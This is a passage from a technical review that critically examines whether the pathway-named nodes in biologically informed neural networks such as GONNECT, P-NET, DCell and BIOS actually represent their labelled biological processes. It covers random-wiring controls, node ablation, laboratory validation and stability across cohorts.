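Lieftinck measured how well each encoder node's activation separated one cancer type from all the others. Many of the results make biological sense. The node for cholesterol metabolism picked out tumours of the liver and the adrenal gland, where cholesterol metabolism is especially active. Nodes for myelination and the regeneration of nerve fibres picked out a type of brain tumour. But the node for the organisation of the material between cells picked out only one of pancreatic cancer and sarcoma, although this organisation is known to be altered in both. The decoder's nodes matched expectations for fewer cancer types,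 and decoder nodes for related processes were hard to tell apart.

Some of the matches have weak support. Lieftinck connects a node for MAP kinase, a signalling enzyme, with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, but the study he cites is about skin cancer in mice exposed to ultraviolet light. The match may be right, but that study does not establish it. The 623 nodes and 32 cancer types form almost 20,000 pairs, and the literature will contain something that fits many of them.

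The liver result also has a simpler explanation. Liver tumours retain much of the liver's gene expression, and genes for cholesterol metabolism are very active in the liver. Almost any weighted sum of those genes, even an untrained plain average, would separate liver tumours from others. Applying the same test to plain averages and to the randomly wired networks would show how much the trained node adds. Lieftinck notes that nobody has a reference measurement of how active each process was in these samples, so he cannot confirm that the network learned the right relationship between genes and processes.

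### Letting the network add links

In another version of GONNECT, Lieftinck allowed links that are absent from Gene Ontology but penalized their weights. Of roughly 3.5 million possible extra links, only 174 ended up with an absolute weight above 0.01. These were enough for the network to match the performance of a fully connected one. One of them joined two terms that Gene Ontology relates through a type of link that Lieftinck had removed while preparing the wiring.

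The strongest new links give less support to the labels. All ten of the strongest links from genes to terms involved the node for ERAD, a process by which cells destroy misfolded proteins. Some of the added genes plausibly belong there, but others are involved in cholesterol transport, insulin sensitivity or the formation of fibres, so the label "ERAD" no longer describes all of the node's inputs. In the original wiring, the ERAD node had only one gene from the dataset. Training can easily use a node with so few genes to carry signals that the other nodes cannot.

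This result differs from that of Nordenstorm and colleagues, who added false links and found that training reduced the weights of those links to almost zero. In GONNECT, training selected the new links that improved the reconstruction. Some of them probably reflect real biology that the database lacks, but a researcher can't identify these by weight alone.

### How the GONNECT preprint changed

Lieftinck, Verlaan and Reinders released the work as a preprint in November 2025 under the title *GONNECT: A Gene Ontology-guided Neural Network for Explainable Cancer Typing*. They wrote in the abstract that the network can learn which biological processes are distinctive for different cancers. In 2026, Verlaan, Lieftinck and colleagues retitled it *A critical evaluation of Gene Ontology priors in biologically-informed neural networks*. Verlaan is now the first author, sharing equal credit with Lieftinck,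 and W. Mwine is a new co-author.

The paper's original data deposit, *Data underlying the publication* (2025), contained the gene expression data and the Gene Ontology files. According to the page for the GONNECT software, which the team released in August 2026, the deposit now also includes node activations, trained networks, "permutation nulls" (reference results from shuffled data) and results from gene set enrichment analysis. This analysis tests whether a pathway's genes are collectively more or less active in some samples, without training a network. The code adds comparisons with VEGA and OntoVAE, two other autoencoders with biological wiring in the decoder.

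The liver result needed comparisons like these, but the software page does not give their outcome. The new title suggests that the team has become more sceptical of Gene Ontology wiring, but it is not evidence about any particular node. The favourable results above come from the 2025 thesis.

### Damaged graphs in graph neural networks

Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, damaged the graphs of two published graph neural networks that classify cancers into subtypes. Removing every link lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that uses no graph, was more accurate than both models with their graphs intact.

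One reason is that the models can bypass the graph. Li and Nabavi's model, for instance, has a fully connected branch that processes the same data in parallel. Li and Nabavi reported that their model was 5.6% more accurate on breast cancer than an ordinary network, but that network had three hidden layers, while the parallel branch had two. When Coşkun and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers, its accuracy was 84.7%, close to the full model's.

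A test in which nothing changes might be insensitive, so Coşkun and colleagues also created artificial data in which the graph was certain to help. There were two groups of 16 genes, and in each sample one group was active. The values of active and inactive genes overlapped by about 90%, so a single gene showed little about which group was active, but a network could reduce the noise by combining genes from the same group. On these data, the graph neural networks beat the models without group information, and so did logistic regression when it received the average of each group.

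Damage to the graph now had clear effects. Accuracy was stable with up to 30% of the links missing, and networks with no links at all did no worse than ordinary ones. Wrong links did more harm than missing ones. When 50% more links were added, all between the two groups, accuracy dropped sharply, and with 80% more it fell to chance. Moving three of the 16 genes in one group to the other made one type of network perform worse than a model with no graph. If pathway networks behave similarly, a gene set with several wrong members could be more harmful than an incomplete one, at least when the network depends on its gene sets.

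Whether a model depends on its wiring seems to vary with the task. Coşkun and colleagues report that EMOGI, an earlier model that predicts which genes cause cancer, performed substantially worse when its developers swapped the ends of links while keeping each gene's number of links. EMOGI classifies the genes themselves, and a gene's neighbours are evidence about it. Coşkun and colleagues also mention an earlier study of STRING, a database of protein interactions, which passed a test of whether a gene's expression can be predicted from its neighbours but did not improve the classification of tumours. GONNECT fits this pattern, because its real links helped it reproduce gene expression. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, a 2025 preprint by P-NET's developers, acknowledges that the kinds of data on which such networks perform well "remain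 poorly understood".

### Replacing one database with another

Wiring from another database, or from another version of the same database, is a more realistic alternative than random wiring because a designer could reasonably have chosen it. Even models built from the same database can have very different nodes. Among the Reactome-based models in *Sparsity is All You Need*, MiNet has 507 pathways, PASNet has 574 and BINN has 2,585. A pathway that ranks first among 507 may appear alongside several of its own sub-pathways in the larger network, and part of its score can shift to them.

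Most existing comparisons concern predictions. *A web server for comparative analysis of single-cell RNA-seq data*, from 2018, compares networks wired by Gene Ontology, networks wired by protein interactions and fully connected networks for recognising cell types. EMOGI's developers also tried several protein interaction graphs. These tests help a designer choose a database, but they do not compare what nodes with the same name compute in each network.

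To test the labels, one could train the same kind of model with two databases, find the processes that both include, and correlate the activations of the matching nodes across patients, ignoring the sign. If two nodes named "DNA repair" have a correlation of 0.2, at least one of them is a poor measure of DNA repair. A high correlation would be harder to interpret because the two gene lists usually overlap, so plain averages over the lists would also correlate. Only agreement beyond that could be attributed to the networks. The same procedure would work for two releases of Gene Ontology, such as the 2019 release used in Deep GONet and the 2024 one used in GONNECT.

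### What equal accuracy implies about a label

A randomly wired network can predict as accurately as a biologically wired network whose node labels are correct, so the random wiring experiments do not show that the labels are false. Suppose the outcome is y = g1 + 2·g2 + g3, with genes 1 and 2 in pathway A and gene 3 in pathway B, and a laboratory finds that the activity of pathway A equals g1 + 2·g2. A linear network with this wiring that predicts y perfectly must compute the same quantity in node A, apart from scale and sign, so the label is correct. If genes 1 and 3 are instead assigned to pathway A and gene 2 to pathway B, the network can still predict y perfectly, but node A computes g1 + g3 and its label is wrong. When the genes vary independently with equal variance, g1 + g3 has a correlation of only 0.32 with the measured activity.

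Better accuracy with real wiring than with random wiring would show that the database groups genes in a way that helps with the task. It would not prove the labels right, because swapping the names of two pathway nodes without changing their links would leave the accuracy advantage the same.

The experiments undermine a common argument for trusting the nodes, that a network built from biological knowledge must have captured the biology if it predicts well. If P-NET's AUC of 0.899 were good evidence for its pathway ranking, an AUC of 0.892 would be nearly as good evidence for the ranking from a network with random pathways.

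## Changing a node and comparing it with measured biology

Controls with shuffled outcomes or random wiring require training a new network. A researcher can also change the activation of one node in a trained network and see whether the predictions change. This shows whether the network uses the node. To find out whether the node represents the process it is named after, the researcher also needs a measurement of that process.

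### Node ablation

Node ablation means fixing a node's activation at a reference value and recording the effect. Let h_v be the activation of node v, r the reference value, and L the average penalty for wrong predictions. The ablation score is

I(v) = L(with h_v replaced by r) − L(original)

In the toy network with four genes, the patient with mutations in A and C had a predicted probability of metastasis of 0.88. Setting the cell cycle node to zero removes its contribution of 1.43, and the probability falls to 0.63. If the tumour had metastasised, the penalty rises from 0.13 to 0.46, and the node's score is the change, 0.33. If it had not, the penalty falls from 2.1 to 1.0 and the score is −1.1, because the node had pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. Some researchers instead record the change in the output, which is the same whether or not the tumour metastasised.

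Unlike DeepLIFT scores, ablation scores do not have to add up to a total. Suppose two nodes each add 5 to the sum that enters the final sigmoid, and nothing else contributes. Removing one node lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Testing the nodes one at a time would therefore make each seem to matter little.

P-NET averages the predictions of six layers, so a node's layer also limits its effect. Ablating a gene node can change all six predictions, but ablating a node in the last layer changes only one, so it can shift the final probability by at most 1/6, or about 0.17. This makes it hard to compare ablation scores between layers.

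### Zero, average or another patient's value

The usual reference values are zero, the node's average over all patients, and a value resampled from another patient. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a network that predicts a numerical outcome perfectly, with nodes that add their activations directly to the output. If a node has average μ and variance σ², ablating it raises the average squared error as follows:

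| Replacement | Increase in error | Node 1 (average 3, variance 1) | Node 2 (average 0, variance 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | σ² + μ² | 10 | 4 |
| Average | σ² | 1 | 4 |
| Resampled | 2σ² | 2 | 8 |

Node 1 looks more important if the replacement is zero, and node 2 looks more important otherwise. The score of 10 is also arbitrary. If node 1 is linear, we can subtract 3 from its offset and add 3 to the output's offset without changing any prediction. The node's average then becomes 0 and its score under zero ablation drops to 1, while the other two scores stay the same.

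Replacing a node's value with its average has a different weakness, since the average may be a value no patient has. A node that outputs 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half has an average of 0, and the later layers may never have received a 0 from it during training. Resampling avoids this, but it can create combinations of values that no patient could have. In the toy network, the cell cycle node might take its value from a patient with a mutation in gene C while the DNA repair node keeps its value from a patient without one.

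Kontolati and colleagues fix each node above and then below its average, as in their plant simulation. Their score for node j is

S_j = ½(|ȳ₊ − ȳ₀| + |ȳ₋ − ȳ₀|)

where ȳ₀ is the average prediction over all plants before the change, and ȳ₊ and ȳ₋ are the averages with the node fixed at the high and low values. They then average the score over many trained networks, which reduces the influence of the random seed.

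Because the score compares average predictions, opposite effects in different plants cancel. Suppose the outcome is hA·hB, where both activations average zero and vary independently. Fixing hA at 1 changes the predictions to hB, but their average stays at zero. The same holds for hB, so both nodes score zero even though the network cannot predict anything without them. Kontolati and colleagues hope to find genes that act through interactions with other genes, but this score would miss a gene that acts only through such interactions.

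### Retraining after the ablation

A researcher who ablates a node can leave the other weights unchanged or retrain the network without the node. In the shared-gene example, node A computes g1 + a·g2, and node B computes the rest of gene 2's effect plus the effect of gene 3. If the genes vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, fixing node A at zero without retraining raises the squared error by 1 + a². The increase is 1 in a network with a = 0 and 5 in one with a = 2.

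Retraining changes the result, because node B can then take over the whole effect of gene 2. The network loses only the effect of gene 1, so the error rises by 1 whatever the arbitrary number a was before.

After retraining, the score instead measures how much the prediction depends on information that the network cannot get through other nodes. If gene 1 also belonged to a third pathway, that pathway's node could carry gene 1's information as well, and pathway A would score zero even if both genes acted only through pathway A in the cell. Genes that usually change together can also substitute for one another. Retraining is therefore suitable for testing whether a gene set adds anything to the prediction, but not for auditing a published network.

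Cells compensate for lost parts too. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) notes that when researchers knock out a gene, other genes may partly take over its role, so the biological process weakens but does not stop. A network retrained without a pathway node compensates because its gene sets overlap or its inputs are correlated. This compensation need not match the cell's, so retraining doesn't predict what a cell would do without the pathway.

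With or without retraining, ablation gives evidence about whether the network uses a node, and changing the node's label would not change its score. A node can also track its labelled process perfectly and still score zero if that process is unrelated to the outcome and the later layers give the node no weight.

### DCell's simulated gene deletions

To simulate a disruption in DCell, the user deletes one gene or a pair, and the network computes the states of the affected subsystems and then the strain's growth. The deletion affects every subsystem that contains a deleted gene, whereas node ablation directly changes only one. Gene deletion is closer to a laboratory experiment than ablation is, because geneticists can build the same strain and measure how fast it grows.

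In *Developing the D-Cell*, Ideker describes the simulated growth as nearly as accurate as laboratory observations. This strongly supports DCell's output but does not test its subsystems, because DCell learned to predict growth directly. According to *Technologies for whole-cell modeling*, it learned from 23 million phenotypes.

Ma and colleagues maintain that the mechanisms DCell suggests can be validated. Validating a subsystem's state requires laboratory measurements of that subsystem across many strains, which yeast geneticists have for some processes. One is the unfolded protein response, a cell's reaction to misfolded proteins. Geneticists put a fluorescent reporter of this response into about 4,500 strains, each with one gene deleted. They also treated cells with different doses of a chemical that causes misfolding and confirmed that the reporter responded to the dose. The state of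 a DCell subsystem named after the response should correlate with the reporter's signal across these strains, and more strongly than the states of related subsystems such as protein folding do.

This comparison is difficult because each DCell subsystem is a bank of neurons, while the reporter gives a single reading. A researcher might look for the weighted sum of the neurons that best matches the reporter, but with enough neurons, some sum will match fairly well even if the neurons are unrelated to it. Over 4,500 strains, the best sum of 1,075 unrelated neurons, the number in the largest subsystems, would account for about 24% of the reporter's variance, compared with 0.4% for the 20 neurons in the smallest. The researcher should therefore choose the weights on some strains, test them on others, and compare the subsystem with alternatives that have the same number of neurons.

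The news article *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018) makes the bolder claim that the virtual cell "knows" when a new arrangement isn't biologically possible. The network doesn't know this, although its predictions may get worse when someone rearranges its subsystems. Worse predictions, like an advantage over random wiring, would be evidence about the hierarchy but not about any subsystem's label.

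### Gene nodes in maize

Kontolati and colleagues compared the hidden nodes of a maize network with measured gene activity in the first version of their preprint, from October 2025. The network predicts flowering time from DNA markers, which are places where the DNA differs between plants. Each hidden node is named after a gene, and researchers had measured how active each gene was in the leaves of the same maize lines. Kontolati and colleagues did not train the nodes to match these measurements, but they report that the nodes with the largest effects on the predictions correlated strongly with the activity of the genes they were named after.

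The data cover 693 inbred lines from seven groups, including popcorn, sweet corn and tropical maize. The network predicts the number of days until the male flowers shed pollen and until the silks appear, each recorded in Nebraska and Michigan. It learned from a fifth of the lines, and its predictions for the rest had a rank correlation of about 0.63 to 0.66 with the actual flowering times.

Kontolati and colleagues used gene activity to decide how to wire this network, but not as an input to it. They first used a linear model to find about 1,000 genes, out of nearly 25,000, whose activity helped predict flowering time. For each of these genes, they selected the 20 markers, out of 3.2 million, most strongly associated with its activity, and connected only those markers to the gene's node.

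A node can therefore correlate with its gene's activity without having learned much. Suppose one of its 20 markers has a correlation of 0.6 with the gene's activity. A node that copied this marker and ignored the other 19 would have the same correlation, whether or not the gene affects flowering. A fair test would compare the node with an untrained node that has the same markers, or with a node trained to predict an unrelated trait.

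The link between large effects and strong correlations could also arise from flowering time. If two quantities are related only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third. For example, if a gene's activity has a correlation of 0.5 with flowering time, a node with a correlation of 0.7 with flowering time would have a correlation of 0.35 with the gene's activity, and a node with a correlation of 0.1 would have 0.05. Nodes with large effects on the prediction tend to be closely related to flowering time, so they would match their genes better even if they carried no information specific to those genes. Differences between the seven groups of maize could have a similar effect, since groups that differ in their markers may also differ in gene activity and flowering time. Calculating the correlations within each group would remove the effect of these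 differences.

Kontolati and colleagues chose which nodes to show by their correlations. For each outcome, they plot four genes with high correlations. To compare effects, they use 15 genes with high correlations and 15 with correlations close to zero. They don't report an average over all of the roughly 1,000 nodes, so it is unclear how common a good match is. For the 15 genes near zero, the activation claim evidently fails. One possible reason is that some of a node's 20 markers may have matched the gene's activity by chance, since there were only about 138 lines and 3.2 million markers to choose from.

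As further support, Kontolati and colleagues note that the 100 nodes with the largest effects include those for four genes that an earlier study had linked to flowering: *zcn8*, *zap1*, *zmm15* and *zcn14*. That study found between 14 and 17 such genes per outcome. If about 15 of 1,000 nodes belonged to such genes, a random list of 100 would contain only one or two of them. But the earlier study used the same maize lines, gene activities and flowering times, so the agreement shows that two methods found similar patterns in one dataset. It also tells us more about which genes matter than about what the nodes mean.

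Kontolati and colleagues also replaced the selected genes with random ones, and accuracy dropped significantly. It dropped further when the markers were random too. They attribute the accuracy to the biological wiring, but their test also removed the inputs most informative about flowering. Simple linear models also improved when given the selected genes or markers. A test of the wiring alone would keep all the selected markers and shuffle which gene node each one feeds.

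The same preprint's second case is a simulation of bud growth, where the network's wiring was complete and correct. In the October 2025 version, after training on the outcome alone, the sucrose node correlated strongly with its simulated quantity, but most of the hormone nodes correlated little with theirs. In the 2026 version, the auxin and cytokinin nodes also had correlations of nearly 0.9. The simulated task was the same, so whether these nodes match their names apparently depends on details of the network or its training. The 2025 abstract says that in both cases, sensitive nodes correlate with the "experimental quantities they represent". In the simulation, the evidence for this is a single node, and the quantities came from equations.

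### The MDM4 experiments

P-NET's best-known laboratory follow-up concerned *MDM4*, one of its highly ranked genes. Elmarakeby and colleagues first examined an earlier screen in LNCaP cells, a prostate cancer cell line that depends on the receptor for male hormones. The screen tested 17,255 DNA sequences, each making a cell produce more of one protein. The cells grew for 25 days with enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the receptor. Cells that produced extra MDM4 were significantly more resistant to the drug, and the effect was stronger than for the other genes the researchers highlighted, including the cell cycle genes *CDK4* and *CDK6*.

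This screen fits P-NET's finding more closely than the CRISPR experiment does. Resistant tumours often have extra copies of *MDM4*, and the screen showed that extra MDM4 promotes resistance. The CRISPR experiment removed the gene instead, and cells can need a gene to survive even if that gene did not make the cancer resistant.

Many of the cell lines are also closely related. All four lines in the CRISPR experiment (LNCaP, LNCaP Abl, LNCaP 95 and C4-2) descend from one patient's cancer. The MDM4-blocking drug had a stronger effect on five lines with intact *TP53* than on three with mutated *TP53*, but those five also descend from one patient's cancer, so something else they share could have contributed to the difference.

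Even so, the experiments are good evidence that *MDM4* matters in at least some prostate cancers. They are weaker evidence for P-NET's ranking, because they include no comparison with genes that P-NET ranked low. A simple count would also have drawn attention to *MDM4*, since high amplification of the gene was far more common in resistant tumours (χ² = 40.8, p < 0.00001). The screen could be used for a broader test with little extra work. Across all the genes in both P-NET and the screen, one could check whether those with higher importance scores also tend to cause more resistance when cells overexpress them.

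The experiments measured the growth and viability of cells and the amount of MDM4 protein. P-NET also gave high scores to pathways such as cell cycle checkpoints and transcriptional regulation by *TP53*, but the experiments didn't measure the activity of these pathways, so they didn't test a pathway node. The 2026 review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* cites *MDM4* as a potential therapeutic target found through P-NET. This claim is about a gene, so it could be right even if every pathway label in the network were wrong.

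### A stricter test of a label

To test a label directly, a researcher would disturb the named process, measure how much it changed, and give the network the corresponding input. The node should respond as the process did, and nodes for processes that did not change should not respond. The labeled node should also track the measurements better than other nodes that share some of its genes.

The shared-gene example shows why the rivals matter. Suppose laboratory measurements establish that the real activity of pathway A is g1 + 2·g2 and that of pathway B is g3. A network with a = 0 predicts the outcome perfectly, but its node A computes g1 and its node B computes g3 + 2·g2. Start with all three genes at 1 and set one of them to zero:

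| Gene removed | Change in real A | Change in node A | Change in real B | Change in node B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Gene 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A researcher who removed only genes 1 and 3 would conclude that both labels are right. Removing gene 2 exposes the error, because the real pathway A responds but node B changes instead of node A. If the genes vary independently with equal variance, the measured activity of pathway A has a correlation of 0.45 with node A and 0.80 with node B. A researcher who checked only node A might take the 0.45 as modest support for its label. The test therefore has to include genes that pathways share, because they are the most likely to lead to wrong labels.

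*Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* notes that in real experiments, knocking out one gene probably affects several processes at once. If a "DNA repair" node responds to the loss of a cell cycle gene, the label may be wrong, or DNA repair may really have changed. The researcher has to measure both processes to tell which. The researcher also can't assume that a knockout stopped the gene's process, since other genes may have kept it going.

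The disturbance has to be one that the network's inputs can represent. A drug that blocks MDM4 changes proteins but not the mutations and copy numbers that P-NET takes as input, so every P-NET node has the same activation before and after treatment. Only a genetic disturbance, such as a CRISPR deletion recorded as a lost gene, could test its pathway nodes. DCell could likewise be used in the test with deletion strains, but it has no input for the chemical that causes proteins to misfold.

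Networks that take gene expression as input can respond to drugs and other treatments, but a response is easier to produce in these networks. The 2023 review *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* describes the autoencoder VEGA as useful for understanding how cells of a given type respond to various perturbations. If a treatment raises the expression of most genes in a pathway, the plain average of those genes will rise too, so the node has to track the process better than this average does. The process should also be measured using something other than the expression values the network receives. For DNA repair, this could be the number of DNA breaks that remain some hours after irradiation.

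*Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* uses data from Perturb-seq, in which researchers switch off one or more genes and then measure gene expression in single cells. These experiments could supply many of the disturbances for the test. The test would also need a separate measurement of the process in cells with the same knockouts. Researchers could then run the test on replicate networks and count how many labels pass in all of them.

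## Training on other patients, cohorts and diseases

Measuring a pathway in living tissue is expensive, but retraining a network on different data takes little more than a computer. Researchers can divide the same patients into new training and test sets, add noise to the inputs, or move to a new cohort with the same disease or to a different disease. A node that deserves its label should respond to each change in its own way:

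| Change | Activation | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| New split of the same patients | Nearly the same for each patient, apart from sign and scale | Nearly the same |
| Noise added to inputs | Becomes gradually less precise | Falls gradually |
| New cohort, same disease | Still tracks the named process | Similar, if the patients are similar |
| Different disease | Still tracks the named process | May rise, fall or change direction |

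A node named "DNA repair" should track DNA repair in lung tumours as well as in prostate tumours, because the label isn't specific to an organ. But the node's importance score can differ between the two cancers without the label being wrong, since DNA repair may help predict metastasis in only one of them. Most of the experiments below compare importance scores. One could compare activations by running the same patients' profiles through networks trained on different data and correlating the matching nodes.

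### New splits and resampled patients

In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into ten parts and train ten networks, each with a different part left out. Any two of these networks share eight of their nine training parts, or 89% of their training patients. With five folds, they share 75%. Networks from different folds therefore usually agree more than networks trained on separate groups of patients would.

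Glettig and colleagues ran their version of P-NET and several other models repeatedly and compared the 20 most important genes from each run. Random forests and support vector machines, two simpler methods, gave more stable lists than any of the neural networks. Among the neural networks, the sparse ones gave the most stable lists.

They divided each pathway node's average importance by its standard deviation over the runs. This ratio was very high for some nodes in P-NET, especially in the layers of narrow pathways, but for few nodes in a network with random links. They take this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent relevant biology. The comparison would be much weaker evidence if they drew new random links for each run, because a node in the random network would have different inputs each time and could hardly have a stable score.

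Glettig and colleagues' own results also include a stable node with a puzzling label. They trained P-NET to predict whether cancer cells have a mutation in *TP53*. In the first pathway layer, the node for a p53 response to DNA damage had the highest ratio, 3.96, as one would hope. The node for "Trafficking of AMPA receptors", a process by which neurons adjust their sensitivity to signals, ranked third at 2.66. They discuss the p53 pathways but not this one. The AMPA node may score well because of a few genes that its pathway shares with others.

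In *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, the pathway-based methods Pathformer and DeePathNet were among the deep-learning methods with the most consistent top-ranked genes. The rankings cover only genes, so we can't tell from them whether the pathways were equally stable.

The bootstrap is a more severe test. It draws patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original cohort, so each sample leaves out about 37% of the patients. *An interpretable Hallmark pathway activity classifier* (2026) applies it to a model that distinguishes invasive cervical cancer from its precursor by the activity of eight pathways. The model is not a neural network, but the method would work for one. Over 1,000 samples, the selection procedure chose five of the eight pathways between 72.5% and 88.2% of the time. It chose WNT signalling in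 only 35.6% of samples and bile acid metabolism in 32.1%, although both are in the published model.

A network's predictions can be stable even when its internals are not. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* describes a network that learns a separate curve for each link from a gene to a pathway. The curves were not reproducible across ten cross-validation networks. Yet the risk score, applied without retraining, separated patients with good and bad outcomes in the two larger of four outside cohorts. The other two cohorts had only 18 and 28 events, too few to tell whether the score worked there.

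### Noise in the measurements

A researcher can add noise to the inputs of a trained network without retraining it. Suppose a pathway node averages 25 genes with equal weights, and each gene has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in the node's activation then has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because the errors partly cancel. If the node uses only one of the 25 genes, the standard deviation is 0.5. An unusually sensitive node may therefore be using far fewer genes than its label suggests. For mutation data, where inputs are 0 or 1, the researcher could instead delete mutations at roughly the rate sequencing misses them.

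Retraining on noisy data can change the ranking of nodes even if every node was faithful before. Suppose the outcome equals the value of gene 1, which belongs to pathway A. Gene 2 belongs to pathway B and has no effect on the outcome, but its correlation with gene 1 is 0.9. Both genes have variance 1. With exact measurements, a linear network gives gene 1 a weight of 1 and gene 2 a weight of 0. If we add noise with variance 1 to the measurements of gene 1, the weights with the smallest squared error become 0.16 for gene 1 and 0.76 for gene 2. Pathway B now ranks well above pathway A, although only the measurements have changed.

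Different laboratories can use different methods, and one method may measure a gene well while another measures it badly. A change in a node's importance between cohorts from different laboratories is therefore weaker evidence against its label than a change between splits of one cohort.

### Smoking, age and cholesterol in four cohorts

*Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data* (van Hilten, van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test on new cohorts. It presents the final version of BIOS, the only model with replicates in Esser-Skala and Fortelny's review. The data come from the blood of 2,940 people in four Dutch cohorts and include gene expression and DNA methylation, which consists of chemical marks on DNA that can affect how active a gene is. The main network has a node for each of 10,404 genes, which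 combines the gene's expression with a summary of the methylation sites nearest to it.

Van Hilten and colleagues held out one cohort at a time for testing and trained the network on 75% of the people in the other three. They repeated this with ten random seeds for each held-out cohort. They measured a gene's importance as its share of the network's total weight, computed by multiplying the absolute weights along each path to the output. If all genes were equally important, each would have a share of about 0.01%.

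The networks distinguished current smokers from people who had never smoked with an average AUC of 0.95. *GPR15* ranked first or second whichever cohort was held out, and *AHRR* was important in three of the four cases. Seven other genes had shares above 1% in three of the four cases, and earlier studies had linked all seven to smoking. The shares still differed noticeably between cohorts and seeds.

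The importance of the *GPR15* node was stable, but the measurements behind it varied. On average, 79.8% of the node's weight came from the gene's expression and the rest from methylation, with a standard deviation of 33.3 percentage points. A spread that large is possible only if methylation supplied most of the weight in some cases.

The age predictions were less uniform. The average error was about five years, but the explained variance was only 0.40 for the Rotterdam Study, compared with 0.94 for held-out people from the training cohorts. The average age was 68 in the Rotterdam Study and 38 in the youngest cohort. Six genes had shares above 0.30%, about 30 times an equal share, in three of the four cases. None of the six is in either of two well-known formulas that estimate age from methylation. They may be real markers that the formulas lack, but consistency alone can't establish that.

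When van Hilten and colleagues reduced the age networks' activations to their main patterns of variation, the strongest pattern separated men from women perfectly, mostly because of genes on the X chromosome. Age was the second pattern. In a cohort with a different proportion of women, the average activations of many nodes would therefore differ even if people aged in exactly the same way.

For LDL cholesterol, the networks explained up to 17% of the variance in held-out people from the training cohorts. LifeLines was the only new cohort in which they explained any variance, and the figure there was just 7%. No gene had a share above 0.052% in that case. This left little to interpret, and van Hilten and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

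The smoking result is good evidence that gene nodes can keep their importance across cohorts when the signal is strong. But the four rankings are not fully independent, because any two training sets share two of their three cohorts, and all the cohorts followed the same laboratory procedures. A stricter test would train one network per cohort and compare the four rankings. Smoking is also an easy case because it directly changes methylation and gene expression, so the important genes reflect the effects of smoking rather than its causes.

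The test provides little evidence about pathway nodes. Van Hilten and colleagues also built a version with three layers of pathways, but the extra layers didn't improve the predictions, and their detailed comparison between cohorts is of genes.

### P-NET on four cancers

Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied P-NET to different diseases, using MSK-IMPACT 2017, a collection of tumours in which a hospital had sequenced a few hundred genes. They trained separate networks to distinguish primary from metastatic samples of non-small cell lung cancer (1,668 samples), breast cancer (1,337), colorectal cancer (1,007) and prostate cancer (717). The inputs were mutations in 414 genes and copy numbers of 410. For each cancer, they trained 51 networks on the real outcomes and 51 on shuffled ones, and averaged each node's scores.

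The raw scores for different cancers had correlations between 0.55 and 0.83. Esser-Skala and Fortelny took this as a sign that the scores were not specific to the disease and probably came from other factors, such as network biases, although researchers in most fields would welcome such agreement between separate groups of patients. Their interpretation assumes that the important nodes should differ from one cancer to another. The networks certainly shared their wiring, which favours the same well-placed nodes in every cancer.

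Esser-Skala and Fortelny then computed differential scores by subtracting the shuffled-label scores. The correlations between cancers fell to a range of −0.02 to 0.47. They conclude that the correction removed biases and made the scores more specific to each cancer.

The fall in correlation is what one would expect if they were right, but other explanations also predict it. Suppose all lists of scores have the same variance. Let r be the correlation between the real scores of two cancers and k the correlation between their shuffled-label scores. Let c be the correlation between real and shuffled-label scores, and assume it is the same within and between cancers. The correlation between the differential scores is then

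(r + k − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here are three ways in which a raw correlation of 0.7 could arise and what subtraction would do to it:

| Source of the raw agreement | What the control contains | k and c | Correlation after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared biology | Only noise | 0 | 0.35 |
| Wiring | The wiring's effect and some noise | 0.7 | 0 |
| Partly wiring, partly shared biology | The wiring's effect and some noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |

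In the first row, the control contains no information about bias, yet subtracting it still halves the correlation. All three results are within the range that Esser-Skala and Fortelny observed.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop. If it did, and the variances were equal as assumed, the lowest raw correlation would have fallen from 0.55 to about 0.28, not to −0.02. For at least one pair of cancers, the control seems to have removed something the two had in common. This could be something other than the wiring, because a gene that is often altered in both cancers can score high in both even when the labels are shuffled. Such a gene may be altered often because it matters for cancer.

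Cancers also share real biology, so even a perfect correction might not bring the correlation to zero. *REDE* (2026) compared changes in gene expression, without using neural networks, in nine cohorts covering three cancers. Programmes for the cell cycle and growth recurred in all nine. Other pathways, including interferon and KRAS signalling, changed reproducibly within a cancer but in different directions in different cancers. P-NET's scores are absolute values, so such a difference would look like agreement.

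The interpretation also depends on how well the networks predicted metastasis in each cancer, and the main text does not report their AUCs. If a network learned almost nothing from the real outcomes, it would hardly differ from one trained on shuffled outcomes. Its raw scores would then reflect wiring and alteration frequency, and its differential scores would be mostly noise.

### A reliability check within each cancer

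Separating specificity from noise requires measuring how reproducible the differential scores are within one cancer. A researcher could split the patients with that cancer into two halves, train replicates and shuffled-label controls on each half, and correlate the two lists of differential scores. If the correlation is 0.8 within each cancer and 0.2 between cancers, the scores are specific to the disease, or at least to the group of patients. If it is 0.2 in both comparisons, the low agreement between cancers shows only that the scores are unreliable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny don't report a within-cancer correlation of this kind in the main text, and it can't be calculated from their 51 replicates because all of them were trained on the same patients.

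Differences are often less reliable than the scores they come from. If both kinds of score have reliability ρ, meaning that two independent measurements of each would have a correlation of ρ, then the reliability of their difference is

(ρ − c) / (1 − c)

With ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.6, this is 0.5, so two cancers with identical true differential scores would show a correlation of only 0.5. The highest observed value, 0.47, could then mean nearly perfect agreement, but ρ would have to be measured to know.

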